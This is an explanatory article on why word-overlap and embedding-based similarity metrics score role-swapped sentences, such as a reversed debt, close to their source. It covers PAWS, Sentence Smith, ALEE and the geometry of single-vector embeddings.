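# Why embedding and semantic-similarity metrics miss swapped roles and relational errors in generated text

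## How similarity metrics score a sentence that reverses a debt

A similarity metric scores how close two texts are. Developers use these metrics to grade the output of systems that translate, summarize or draft documents. The metric compares the generated text with a reference, usually a version that a person wrote for the same task and sometimes the source document itself. Some metrics count the words that the two texts share. Others use a language model to turn each text into vectors (long lists of numbers) and then compare the vectors. The scores are easy to compute, and averaged over many texts they agree fairly well with human graders. They are much less reliable when a sentence keeps almost every word of its source but reverses who did what to whom. Such a sentence can still score near the top of the scale.

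Three sentences are enough to show this, and the later sections use them again:

- Source: "The buyer owes the seller 40,000 dollars."
- Swap: "The seller owes the buyer 40,000 dollars."
- Paraphrase: "The seller is owed 40,000 dollars by the buyer."

The swap reverses who owes whom, while the paraphrase reports the original debt from the seller's side. A metric for faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports a generated sentence, should therefore score the paraphrase above the swap.

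### Why developers score text against a reference

Researchers originally turned to similarity metrics because human evaluation was slow. When Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed *BLEU*, a metric for machine translation, in 2002, human evaluation of a translation system could take weeks or months, while developers wanted to know every day whether a change had helped. *BLEU* rests on the assumption that a good machine translation will resemble the work of a professional translator. Two years later, Lin made the same case for summaries in *ROUGE*, citing an estimate that even a simple large-scale manual evaluation would take more than 3,000 hours.

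Papineni and colleagues wrote that BLEU only has to match human judgment over a whole test corpus, and that scores on individual sentences will often differ from it. A system that writes "East Asian economy" scores much lower if every reference happens to read "economy of East Asia", but such accidents cancel out over hundreds of sentences. Someone checking a single sentence in a contract summary can't rely on this averaging.

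Word counting also penalizes rewording. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) point out that, for the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars". Metrics that compare vectors were introduced largely to fix this problem, and to a good extent they did. On the output of 363 translation and captioning systems, Zhang and colleagues found that their metric agreed with human judgments better than existing ones. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about vector metrics in general, but adds that they may do no better than word counting on tasks that demand factual accuracy.

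A reference-based score measures how close a text is to one that somebody already trusts. Closeness is a fair stand-in for correctness if wrong sentences mostly look unlike right ones, but it is a bad one for the debt sentences, which look alike even though one is wrong.

### Counting shared words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a unigram is one word and a bigram is two. Overlap metrics count the n-grams that the candidate (the text under test) shares with the reference. Write m for the number of shared n-grams, c for the number in the candidate and r for the number in the reference. Precision, recall and their harmonic mean, F1, are then

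$$P = \frac{m}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{c+r}.$$

BLEU is based on precision and ROUGE-N on recall. A repeated word counts only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a candidate that consists of "the" seven times, scored against "The cat is on the mat". Its unigram precision would be 7/7 without this limit but is 2/7 with it, because "the" occurs twice in the reference.

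The false swap scores higher than the paraphrase on both unigram and bigram F1. For this comparison, the debt sentences are in lower case without the final period, and "40,000" is one token (the unit that a program counts). The source has seven tokens. The swap has the same seven, so m = 7 and its unigram F1 is 14/14, or 1.00. The paraphrase has nine tokens and shares six with the source ("the" twice, "buyer", "seller", "40,000" and "dollars"), for a unigram F1 of 12/16, or 0.75. The source and the swap have six bigrams each and share four ("the buyer", "owes the", "the seller" and "40,000 dollars"), for an F1 of 8/12, or 0.67. The paraphrase has eight bigrams and shares three with the source, for an F1 of 6/14, or 0.43.

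| Score against the source | Swap (false) | Paraphrase (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram F1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Bigram F1 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L (longest common subsequence), F1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-S (word pairs in order, any gap), F1 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Token Jaccard | 1.00 | 0.56 |

Token Jaccard is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in both together, so it ignores word order. Lin designed ROUGE-L and ROUGE-S to be sensitive to order. His example takes "police killed the gunman" as the reference and compares "police kill the gunman" with "the gunman kill police". Both candidates share exactly one bigram with the reference, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 scores them equally. ROUGE-L counts the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, and it gives them 0.75 and 0.50. It ranks the faithful candidate higher because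 that candidate happens to keep the reference's word order. The debt paraphrase changes the order of the source, so their longest common series is only four words, "the seller 40,000 dollars", while the swapped sentence shares five with the source, "the owes the 40,000 dollars".

Longer n-grams do not correct the ranking either. Neither candidate shares a trigram with the source, so both score zero. The swap also outscores a light rewording that stays in the active voice. "The buyer owes 40,000 dollars to the seller" scores 0.93 on unigrams and 0.62 on bigrams, both lower than the swap's scores.

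The swapped sentence shares more words with the source than the paraphrase does, which arguably makes the comparison unfair. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that removes this advantage. The test plants an error in a good human-written text, and a metric fails if the damaged version does not score worse than the clean one. Here the clean text is the paraphrase and the damaged one is "The buyer is owed 40,000 dollars by the seller". Against the source, both score 0.75 on unigrams, 0.43 on bigrams and 0.50 on ROUGE-L, so all three metrics fail.

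Counting "40,000" as one token is a simplification, because many language models use tokenizers that split numbers. *FinNuE* (2025), a study of financial text, shows "3.56" split into "3", "." and "56". If "40,000" becomes three tokens, the unigram scores are 1.00 and 0.80, and the bigram scores are 0.75 and 0.56. The gap narrows a little, but the order stays the same.

### Comparing whole sentences as vectors

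A sentence embedding is one vector that a model produces to stand for a whole text. The usual way to compare two of them, according to *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025), is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Treating a smaller angle as a closer meaning is an assumption. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that for some simple linear models the cosines are arbitrary, because they depend on technical choices made in training. Their proofs do not cover the large models now in use, though the researchers suspect similar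 effects there. The problem with the debt sentences is more basic and would remain even if cosines were never arbitrary.

The simplest sentence embedding looks up a fixed vector for each word and averages them. Write **w** for a word's vector. The source becomes

$$\mathbf{s} = \tfrac{1}{7}\left(2\mathbf{w}_{\text{the}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{buyer}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{owes}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{seller}} + \mathbf{w}_{40{,}000} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{dollars}}\right).$$

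Swapping the debtor and creditor only changes the order in which the word vectors are added, which doesn't affect their sum. The two sentences therefore have the same embedding, and their cosine similarity is exactly 1, whichever word vectors one uses. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) makes the same point with "dog chased human" and "human chased dog".

The paraphrase adds "is", "owed" and "by", which changes its average vector. If every word has its own axis, so that different words have zero similarity, the paraphrase's cosine with the source is 8/(3√11), or about 0.80. Trained vectors place "owed" close to "owes" and would raise that figure, but not above 1, so the true paraphrase can at best tie with the reversed sentence.

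### BERTScore and the effect of context

Modern language models do not use one fixed vector per word. They compute a vector for each token from the whole sentence around it, so that "bank" in a sentence about rivers gets a different vector from "bank" in a sentence about loans. BERTScore, the metric of Zhang and colleagues, compares texts token by token with vectors of this kind, which it takes from BERT (a language model from 2018) or one of its relatives. Let the reference *x* have token vectors **x**ᵢ and the candidate *x̂* have token vectors **x̂**ⱼ, all scaled to length one so that a dot product is a cosine. Then

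$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

To compute recall, the metric matches each reference token to the most similar candidate token and averages the cosine similarities of those matches. To compute precision, it matches each candidate token to the most similar reference token and averages in the same way. An optional weighting makes rare words count for more.

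These formulas have no term for word position, so "buyer" before the verb can match "buyer" after it without penalty. With fixed word vectors, every token in the swapped sentence would have an exact match, and precision, recall and F1 would all be 1. Any penalty for the reversal must therefore come from the way context changes the token vectors. Zhang and colleagues expected such a penalty. They criticized BLEU for only mildly penalizing the change from "A because B" to "B because A", and argued that context-dependent vectors capture order well.

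Context does push the score below 1. The vector for "buyer" reflects a place before "owes" in the source and after it in the swap, so the two vectors differ, but not by much, because the word, its neighbors and the topic are the same. Averaging over all the tokens then dilutes the difference. Suppose, for illustration, that the two "buyer" vectors have a cosine of 0.85, the two "seller" vectors likewise, and the other five tokens match at 0.98. The score is (2 × 0.85 + 5 × 0.98)/7, or 0.94. In a sentence of thirty tokens, the same reversal would score 0.97. *LexFlip* (2026) reports a BERTScore of 0.982 for edits that changed a provision's legal force, in a test on French-language sentences from two Quebec statutes. Identical text scored 1.000 and unrelated text 0.193.

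The matching step can also pair the wrong numbers. *FinNuE* shows it matching the "4" of "4%" to the "40" of "40%", with a high cosine similarity, because the two tokens share a digit.

Sentence embeddings from context-dependent models behave much the same way, and many of these models still average their token vectors at the end. Jina AI, a company that makes embedding models, reported a cosine of 0.9884 between "Flight from Berlin to Amsterdam" and "Flight from Amsterdam to Berlin" on its own model, and 0.9457 on an earlier model between "Coffee tastes better than tea" and the reverse. Further training on about 11,000 examples, most of them about negation, lowered the coffee score to 0.8759. Averaging explains only part of the problem, since a model that uses the vector of a single special token instead gave a cosine of 0.9304 between "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and a scrambled version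 of the same words. A later section covers the geometric reasons why one vector represents direction so weakly.

If faithful paraphrases scored even higher than reversed sentences, a user could catch the reversals by setting a stricter cutoff. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison as in the debt sentences in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* They took 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and compared each with a swapped version ("the author saved the lawyer") and a passive one ("the author was saved by the lawyer"). In all four language models they examined, the swap was closer to the original than the passive was. When 120 people rated such pairs for similarity, they rated the passive as closer.

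These results come from models trained only to predict words, without the extra training that makers of embedding models add. Some of BERT's attention heads, the components that control how much each token's vector draws on the others, did reliably separate the two role assignments. So the model extracts the role information, but that information has little weight in the overall cosine.

BERTScore's raw scores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues rescaled them. They estimated a baseline b, the average score of a million random sentence pairs, and replaced each score R with (R − b)/(1 − b). With a baseline of 0.80, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.75, which readers are more likely to take as a warning. Rescaling doesn't change the order of any two candidates, so a sentence with swapped roles that outranked a paraphrase before rescaling still outranks it afterwards.

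In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, an audit of cosine cutoffs in working software, Frias (2026) describes such a score as a measure of how much the wording changed. People reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they replace nearly every word when they agree with it in their own words. In natural text, then, a reversal can score as more similar to the original than a faithful paraphrase does.

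### The errors and the terms for them

A semantic role is the part a participant plays in an event. In "Sasha broke the window", an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2023), Sasha is the agent, who causes the event, and the window is the theme, the thing most directly affected. Many writers, including Denning and colleagues, call the theme the "patient". A participant can keep the same role when the grammar changes. XYZ Corporation is the buyer in both "XYZ Corporation bought the stock" and "The stock was bought by XYZ Corporation". These labels fit owing awkwardly, since nobody owes money as a deliberate act. Jurafsky and Martin note that linguists have never agreed on a universal list of roles, and some databases define them verb by verb. For "owe", the roles of debtor, creditor and amount are enough.

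A role swap is an edit or error that exchanges two participants' roles but keeps the words, as when "the lawyer saved the author" becomes "the author saved the lawyer". It is one kind of relational error, in which a statement names real people, things or sources but connects them wrongly. The other kind relevant here attributes a true statement to the wrong source. Suppose a trial court ruled that the buyer owes the seller 40,000 dollars, and a summary says that "The appeal court held that the buyer owes the seller 40,000 dollars." The summary gets the direction and amount of the debt right but names the wrong court. Its unigram F1 against the same sentence with "trial" in place of "appeal" is 0.92.

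A court's holding is the rule or outcome it decides. If the judge orders the buyer to pay, that order is part of the holding. If the seller also argued that the buyer must pay interest, and the judge mentioned and rejected that argument, "the buyer must pay interest" is not a holding, even though those words appear in the opinion. Misattributing the argument to the court is harder to catch than a role swap in one respect. The generated sentence can match a passage of the opinion word for word, while the text showing who was speaking may be a paragraph earlier, outside what the metric compares.

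Most of the proposed replacements for similarity use either entailment or relation triples. One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. For example, "The buyer owes the seller 40,000 dollars" entails "The buyer owes somebody money". Natural language inference (NLI) models predict whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The source and the paraphrase entail each other, but the source does not entail the swap. The source does not strictly contradict the swap either, since two people can owe each other money, but a reader who knows of only one debt will take the swap as an error. A relation triple states a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The source gives (buyer, owes, seller) and the swap gives (seller, owes, buyer), so a program that compares triples can detect the difference directly if it extracts them correctly.

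Researchers often compare metrics by AUROC, the chance that a metric scores a random good item above a random bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a metric gives three faithful sentences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.7 and 0.3. The faithful sentence scores higher in five of the six faithful-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The debt sentences form a single pair, and every overlap score in the table is higher for the false sentence, so the AUROC is 0. Larger samples can also produce an AUROC of 0. Frias built a test from reversals that kept their wording and agreements that changed it, and cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.000 in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task.

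## Test sets that swap who does what to whom

A developer can't use one hand-made example, like the debt sentences, to estimate how often a metric will go wrong. That takes thousands of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning. Such pairs are rare in ordinary text, so researchers create them.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), short for "Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling", introduced an early test set of this kind. It tests paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. A standard training set for this task was Quora Question Pairs, which has about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. Only about 1,000 of those pairs used exactly the same words, and 80% of these were paraphrases. A model could therefore learn to treat shared words as shared meaning and almost never be penalized for it.

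### How PAWS made its pairs

Most of the non-paraphrases in PAWS come from word swapping. A program tags each word of a real sentence with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organizations. The tags form a template, which the program refills with the sentence's own words, putting only place names in place slots. "Flights from New York to Florida" can become "flights from Florida to New York". A language model scores the results, and the program keeps the best new sentence if it reads about as naturally as the original. About 3% of candidates passed this filter.

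Swapping words usually changes the meaning, so Zhang and his co-workers needed another source of paraphrases. They used back-translation, in which one system translates an English sentence into German and another translates it back. This tends to reorder phrases without changing the meaning, for example by moving "in 1953" from the end of a sentence to the beginning. They kept only results that shared most of their words with the original. They used this method on Wikipedia sentences but not on Quora questions, which the translation systems handled badly.

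Annotators then corrected or rejected clumsy sentences, and five people judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues kept the pairs on which at least four agreed. The two sentences differed in meaning in 88% of the word-swapped pairs from Wikipedia and 67% of those from Quora, compared with about 5% of the back-translated pairs. The final set has 108,463 pairs.

Only some of the swaps in PAWS exchange semantic roles. One pair, "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", exchanges two adjectives, and another exchanges the dates on which a ship was in Rio de Janeiro and Penang. Others are close to the debt case, such as the pair that exchanges the names in "Jerry looks over Tom's shoulder and gets punched." PAWS is best read as a test of sensitivity to word order in general, including role swaps.

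BERT, trained on the Quora pairs, correctly classified 90.5% of ordinary Quora test pairs but only 33.5% of the Quora-based PAWS pairs. All six models in the study scored below 40% on the PAWS pairs. About 31% of those pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than a program that always answered "paraphrase."

Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT to 85.0% on PAWS and left its Quora score at 90.5%. A simple model that compared counts of words and two-word runs improved only from 29.0% to 30.0%, because it couldn't represent the order of distant words. BERT also processed the two sentences together, so it could compare their words directly. Similarity metrics usually can't do this, because they encode each text separately and compare the results afterwards.

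### BERTScore's test on PAWS

The BERTScore team, led by a different Zhang, used PAWS to argue that their metric was robust. They scored 5,000 ordinary Quora pairs and the development set (fewer than 700 pairs) of the Quora-based part of PAWS, using one sentence in each pair as the reference and the other as the candidate. They did not train the metrics on paraphrases. The scores below are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

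| Metric | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| CharacTER (character edits) | 0.698 | 0.650 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |

BLEU and ROUGE-L fell almost to chance, while BERTScore lost 0.076 and still scored highest. The team called this drop slight, which is fair in comparison with BLEU and supports the claim that context-dependent vectors capture some word order. But 0.685 is not a strong score in absolute terms, because it means that a random non-paraphrase outscored a random paraphrase nearly one time in three. CharacTER, which doesn't use a language model, lost less than BERTScore and finished only 0.035 behind it.

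The make-up of the test set also limits the argument. The Quora part of PAWS has no back-translations, so its paraphrases are also word swaps, but ones that kept the meaning. Paraphrases and non-paraphrases both share nearly all their words with the reference, so word overlap doesn't put a faithful candidate at a disadvantage. It does so heavily in the debt example, so a metric could do reasonably well on PAWS and still rank the reversed debt first.

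Frias makes the related objection that a fair audit needs all four combinations of high or low word overlap with same or reversed meaning, and that an adversarial set like PAWS supplies only one. PAWS supplies two, because it has high-overlap paraphrases as well as high-overlap non-paraphrases. But he is right that it has no faithful sentences in substantially different words, which make up most of a summary or translation.

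The BERTScore paper also compares its metric with trained classifiers, but that comparison is unreliable. Its table lists BERT trained on Quora at 0.351 on PAWS, and the paper concludes that such classifiers do worse than random guessing. The figure comes from the PAWS paper, where "AUC" means the area under a precision-recall curve, not the AUROC. Random guessing on a precision-recall curve scores the share of true paraphrases, here about 0.31. So 0.351 is slightly better than guessing, and it is on a different scale from BERTScore's 0.685.

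Newer models have not changed the result much. Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, tested embedding models on English sentence pairs from PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS, selected so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases had the same average word overlap. Overlap alone therefore could not distinguish them. Typical embedding models for search reached AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.65, and the best of 19 models reached 0.70. Matching the two sentences token by token, much as BERTScore does, gave 0.62 to 0.71.

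When a language model with 1.5 billion parameters or more read both sentences in one pass, a simple classifier on its internal state scored 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing the second sentence with an unrelated one reduced the classifier to chance, so it was using the pairing rather than a cue in a single sentence. Reading the sentences together was not always enough. One ready-made model that scores pairs jointly reached 0.94, but others, built to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query, scored 0.55 to 0.64.

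Deng also trained embedding models directly on PAWS. The best model's score on PAWS rose to 0.930, but its score on Quora pairs with matched overlap fell from 0.829 to 0.693, and its agreement with human similarity ratings also dropped.

Metrics appear to handle swaps well in one other study, by He and colleagues. Their stress tests plant errors in good text, including switched nouns, verbs or names. Switching nouns, for example, turns "She went to the office" and "she talked to her staff" into "She went to the staff" and "she talked to her office". They list no failures on these switches for any metric they tried, including BERTScore and ROUGE.

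But a metric passed if its average score fell steadily as the number of switches rose, even if the fall was small. The test also compared each damaged copy only with its original text, not with a faithful paraphrase. And "She went to the staff" is odd English, so a metric's score may fall because of the odd wording.

### Editing a graph of the meaning

PAWS swaps words that have the same tag, regardless of their roles in the sentence. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) instead edits the sentence's meaning, using Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR). AMR represents a sentence as a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose labeled edges are relations. In the graph for "The snake bites the tiger", the node for biting has an ARG0 edge to the snake, which bites, and an ARG1 edge to the tiger, which is bitten.

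The pipeline first parses the sentence into a graph, which a rule then edits. For a role swap, the rule exchanges two randomly chosen nodes, such as the tiger and the snake. A generator then turns the edited graph into a new sentence, "The tiger bites the snake." An entailment model compares this sentence with the original, and the program keeps it only if the model is more than 90% confident that the two contradict each other. The surviving sentence is a foil, a sentence made to resemble the original but with a different meaning. Other rules add a negation, replace a word with its antonym or a more general term, or delete a node.

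Each test item is a triplet of a source sentence *s*, a true paraphrase *p* and a foil *f*. Triplet accuracy is the share of triplets in which the metric places the paraphrase closer to the source than the foil:

$$\mathrm{TACC} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(s,p,f)\in T}\mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{sim}(s,p) > \mathrm{sim}(s,f)\right].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as an error. Random choice gives 0.5. The three debt sentences form such a triplet.

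Li and colleagues ran 29 embedding models on 13,193 triplets. The role-swapped foil scored at least as close to the source as the true paraphrase did in 20.84% of cases. This happened in 29.17% of cases for negations, 30.96% for antonyms and 8.69% for more general terms.

These rates depend heavily on how the paraphrases are worded. The researchers took some triplets from PAWS, whose paraphrases share on average 90% of their distinct words with the source, and the rest from a collection of ChatGPT paraphrases, which share 40%. Over all five kinds of edit, the models' triplet accuracy ranged from 77% to 97% on the PAWS set and from 33% to 82% on the ChatGPT set. Six of the 29 models scored below 50% on the ChatGPT set, so they rated the false sentence as closer to the source more often than the true one. LaBSE fell from 97% to 55%. The false sentence stays close to the source's wording in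 both sets, so a freely worded paraphrase is less likely to score higher than it, as in the debt example.

Models that rank high on a general leaderboard don't necessarily do well on this test. One small model ranked first among the 29 on MTEB, a large benchmark of search, clustering and similarity tasks, but 19th here. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.54.

### The same edit seen from another language

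Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, extended the method to more than 275 languages. They edit an English sentence through its graph as before, but the third member of the triplet is a human translation of the original. A model passes if it places the translation closer to the original sentence than to the edited one.

For the debt example, the translation could be the German "Der Käufer schuldet dem Verkäufer 40.000 Dollar". The model would compare it with "The buyer owes the seller 40,000 dollars" and "The seller owes the buyer 40,000 dollars". The two English sentences contain the same words, and neither shares much wording with the German. Word overlap therefore can't distinguish them, so a metric has to represent who owes whom in some way.

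The role swap is also more precise than in Sentence Smith because it exchanges the ARG0 and ARG1 nodes, usually the agent and the patient, rather than two random nodes. The filter is looser. It rejects a foil if the entailment model predicts that each sentence entails the other, or if it assigns a probability above 0.8 to entailment in either direction. A foil that differs from the source without contradicting it can stay.

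This method produced 334 role-swap foils from FLORES-200, 377 from WMT24++ and 333 from BOUQuET, all collections of translated text. These sets are small for a test that spans so many languages. Each foil is reused with every translation, so an odd one affects the results in up to 275 languages.

The table gives the share of triplets in which the foil won or tied. The rows for Michail and colleagues average the 17 models for which they list results by type of edit.

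| Test | Negated foil | Role-swapped foil |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence Smith, English paraphrases | 29% | 21% |
| ALEE, FLORES-200 (200 languages) | 16% | 21% |
| ALEE, WMT24++ (61 languages) | 16% | 19% |
| ALEE, BOUQuET (275 languages) | 23% | 29% |

On all three collections, role swaps were harder than negations, though not for every model. Antonyms and more general terms gave about as much trouble as role swaps. LaBSE, trained to find translations among misleading near-matches, did better on role swaps than on negations in two of the three collections, and a model from the company Nomic did so in all three. LaBSE also had the second-highest accuracy overall, ahead of an embedding model with eight billion parameters. So size alone doesn't help much, but training on hard near-matches probably does.

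For a paragraph, the program edits only one sentence. Accuracy was 15.4% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences in WMT24++, and 16.0% lower in BOUQuET. These figures average over all four kinds of edit, and Michail and colleagues do not separate out role swaps. The drop is consistent with averaging, which dilutes a small change more in a longer text. A reversed obligation is probably even harder to detect when a whole contract summary is compared with its source.

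### Do the swaps measure what they should?

An error rate of about 20% may underestimate the rate for the kind of reversal that matters in a contract, partly because Sentence Smith keeps only foils that an entailment model confidently labels as contradictions. Many reversals, including the debt swap, do not strictly contradict the original, so an accurate entailment model would label them neutral and the filter would remove them.

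In Li and colleagues' worked example, the role swap turned "I'm happy that things are going so well" into "So happy things are going so well for me". The strict filter dropped the swapped sentence and kept only the negation and the antonym.

To test how much the filter matters, the researchers built another set from the ChatGPT paraphrases, using foils that the entailment model rated 50% to 80% likely to be neutral. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but the ten models that had done best on the original set all scored lower, and the leader's combined score fell from 0.80 to 0.71. The two sets may contain different proportions of each kind of edit, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure the effect on role swaps, but it suggests that the strict filter removes harder cases.

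The looser filter in ALEE solves only part of this problem. If the entailment model wrongly classifies a reversed sentence as a restatement of the original, the program discards the foil as a failed edit. The swaps that are hardest to notice are therefore the most likely to be discarded. Entailment models do miss swaps of subject and object, as a later section covers.

Some of the surviving swaps are also nonsense. In Sentence Smith, a sentence about Jean-Marc Wenger, a Klingau resident who found some gold, became "Jean-Marc Klonau a Wenger resident found gold". In ALEE, a sentence about an effect that a team of astronomers was looking for became one about effects "that the tide looks at". A sentence about a debt could fail in the same way. If the graph puts the money in ARG1, exchanging ARG0 and ARG1 makes the 40,000 dollars the debtor.

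Michail and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that such foils are still valid because their meaning differs from the original. They inspected 200 pairs from each collection and judged at least 99% valid and at least 96% grammatical. In Sentence Smith, two annotators also agreed that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of the pairs they checked, although they rated the foil less fluent than the original in 34% to 45%.

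Validity in this sense is easy to achieve. A model can place a garbled sentence far from the source because it is garbled, or because the generator changed several other words, without representing the roles. But swapping a buyer and a seller can leave an ordinary sentence, as can swapping the parties in a statute, which a later section discusses. The swaps in the study by Denning and colleagues were natural sentences of this kind, and they misled all four language models. That result isn't directly comparable, but like the filter and the nonsense foils, it suggests that the automatic tests probably make role swaps look easier to detect than they are.

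Sentence Smith found negation harder than role swaps, and ALEE found the reverse. The role-swap error rates are close, at 21% in Sentence Smith and 19% to 29% in ALEE. Most of the difference comes from negation, where the error rate was 29% in Sentence Smith and 16% to 23% in ALEE.

The most likely cause is that the two tests pair the foil with different correct sentences. In Sentence Smith, a negated foil copies the source apart from a word such as "not", while the correct sentence is a paraphrase that may change most of the words. The "not" has to change the vector more than all that rewording does, and often it doesn't. In ALEE, the correct sentence is the original English sentence, which differs from the foil only by the "not", so even a weak response to negation is enough for the model to choose correctly. A role swap gives the model no extra word to respond to in either test.

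Other differences between the studies affect the results in the same direction. The contradiction filter keeps most negations, because they usually contradict their source, but only the most blatant role swaps. Sentence Smith's random exchanges often change more of the sentence than swapping only the agent and patient would, which makes those foils easier to reject. The studies also use different models, since ALEE needs multilingual ones. Neither study ran the same models on the same foils under both comparisons, so it is not yet known how much each difference contributes.

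## Why a single vector records the direction of a relation weakly

A language model can work out who did what to whom, as Denning and colleagues found, but that information barely affects the cosine similarity between two sentence embeddings. This is partly because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so every sentence embedding can be treated as having length one. The topic, the participants, the choice of words and the direction of each relation all have to share that length, and whatever gets a small share has little effect on the score.

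### The best vector for two things is close to their sum

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) made a geometric argument of this kind about CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and captions in one shared vector space. A picture of a dog and the caption "a dog" should have a high cosine similarity, and unrelated pictures and captions a low one. Kang and colleagues argue that the vector for a picture of two things should be close to the vector of each thing, so that a search for either one finds the picture, and far from the vectors of everything else.

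Write **u**₁ to **u**_M for the unit vectors of M different concepts, and **z** for the vector of a picture that shows the first two. The best **z** is the unit vector that maximizes

$$\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{u}_1 + \mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{u}_2 - \sum_{j=3}^{M}\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{u}_j \;=\; \mathbf{z}\cdot\Big(2\mathbf{u}_1 + 2\mathbf{u}_2 - \sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{u}_j\Big).$$

If the concept vectors point in all directions about equally, they nearly cancel, and the last sum is close to zero. What remains is largest when **z** points the same way as **u**₁ + **u**₂:

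$$\mathbf{z} = \frac{\mathbf{u}_1+\mathbf{u}_2}{\|\mathbf{u}_1+\mathbf{u}_2\|}.$$

As with averaged word vectors, order makes no difference to the sum, so this vector contains nothing about which thing acted on which.

For the debt sentences, suppose the vector for "buyer" is (1, 0) and the vector for "seller" is (0, 1), both invented for illustration. Their normalized sum is about (0.71, 0.71), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each. If the model uses this sum for any sentence about a debt between the two, the source and the swapped sentence have the same vector, so their cosine is 1.

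To separate the source from the swap, the model needs a third axis for the direction of the debt, positive when the buyer owes. If each sentence has a component of size 0.14 on this axis, the source becomes (0.70, 0.70, 0.14) and the swap becomes (0.70, 0.70, −0.14). Their cosine is 0.49 + 0.49 − 0.02 = 0.96. Both vectors are still almost as close to "buyer" and "seller" as before, so they work nearly as well for search.

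Suppose the true paraphrase keeps the direction of the debt, but its different wording gives it a component of 0.3 along a fourth axis. Its cosine with the source is √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.954, so the false sentence again scores higher. In general, if the direction component has length *h* and the wording component has length *w*, the swap is at a distance of 2*h* from the source and the paraphrase is at a distance of about *w*, so the paraphrase scores lower whenever *w* is more than about twice *h*.

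A larger direction component would fix this, but it would shrink the others, because the squares of all the components must add up to one. With *h* = 0.5, the cosine between source and swap falls to 0.5, but the cosine between the source and "buyer" also falls, from 0.71 to 0.61. A contract sentence with several obligations, two dates and an amount must divide the same total among many more components.

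### How far the proof reaches

Kang and colleagues proved their results for an idealized space. It has no more object concepts than dimensions, the concepts don't overlap in meaning, and each has one representative image and one text. The encoders put every item in its ideal place if such a place exists. The space should meet four requirements: recognizing objects, matching attributes to the right objects, representing spatial relations and representing negation. Kang and colleagues argue that a space that meets the first requirement can't meet any of the others, and that real models can't do better because their encoders are worse and the world is messier.

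In the ideal space, an attribute such as "red" moves the vector for "car" slightly toward the vector for "red", and it moves the vector for "ball" by the same amount. The vector for "a red car and a black ball" is then a sum of four terms, one each for car, ball, red and black. "A black car and a red ball" has the same four terms, so it has the same vector.

The result for relations is weaker. The vector for "x left of y" is (1 − δ) times the vector for the pair, with δ small, plus a perpendicular part of length √(2δ − δ²). In the debt example δ is 0.01, which gives the 0.14 on the direction axis. Images that share a relation should be drawn together, and so should images that share a location, but Kang and colleagues prove that both can't happen at once. In their three-image example, the best perpendicular parts of two images are exact opposites, so the third image's can't point toward both.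 A relation and its reverse can still have different vectors, but they differ only in the small perpendicular part.

One step in the argument is doubtful, because the proof treats the normalized sum as the only acceptable vector when it is just the best one under a particular formula. The first requirement is only that a composition be closer to its parts than to other concepts. Many vectors meet it, including (0.61, 0.61, 0.5), whose cosine with any unrelated perpendicular concept is 0. The argument therefore explains why training for search pulls vectors toward the sum, but it doesn't show that they must lose the order.

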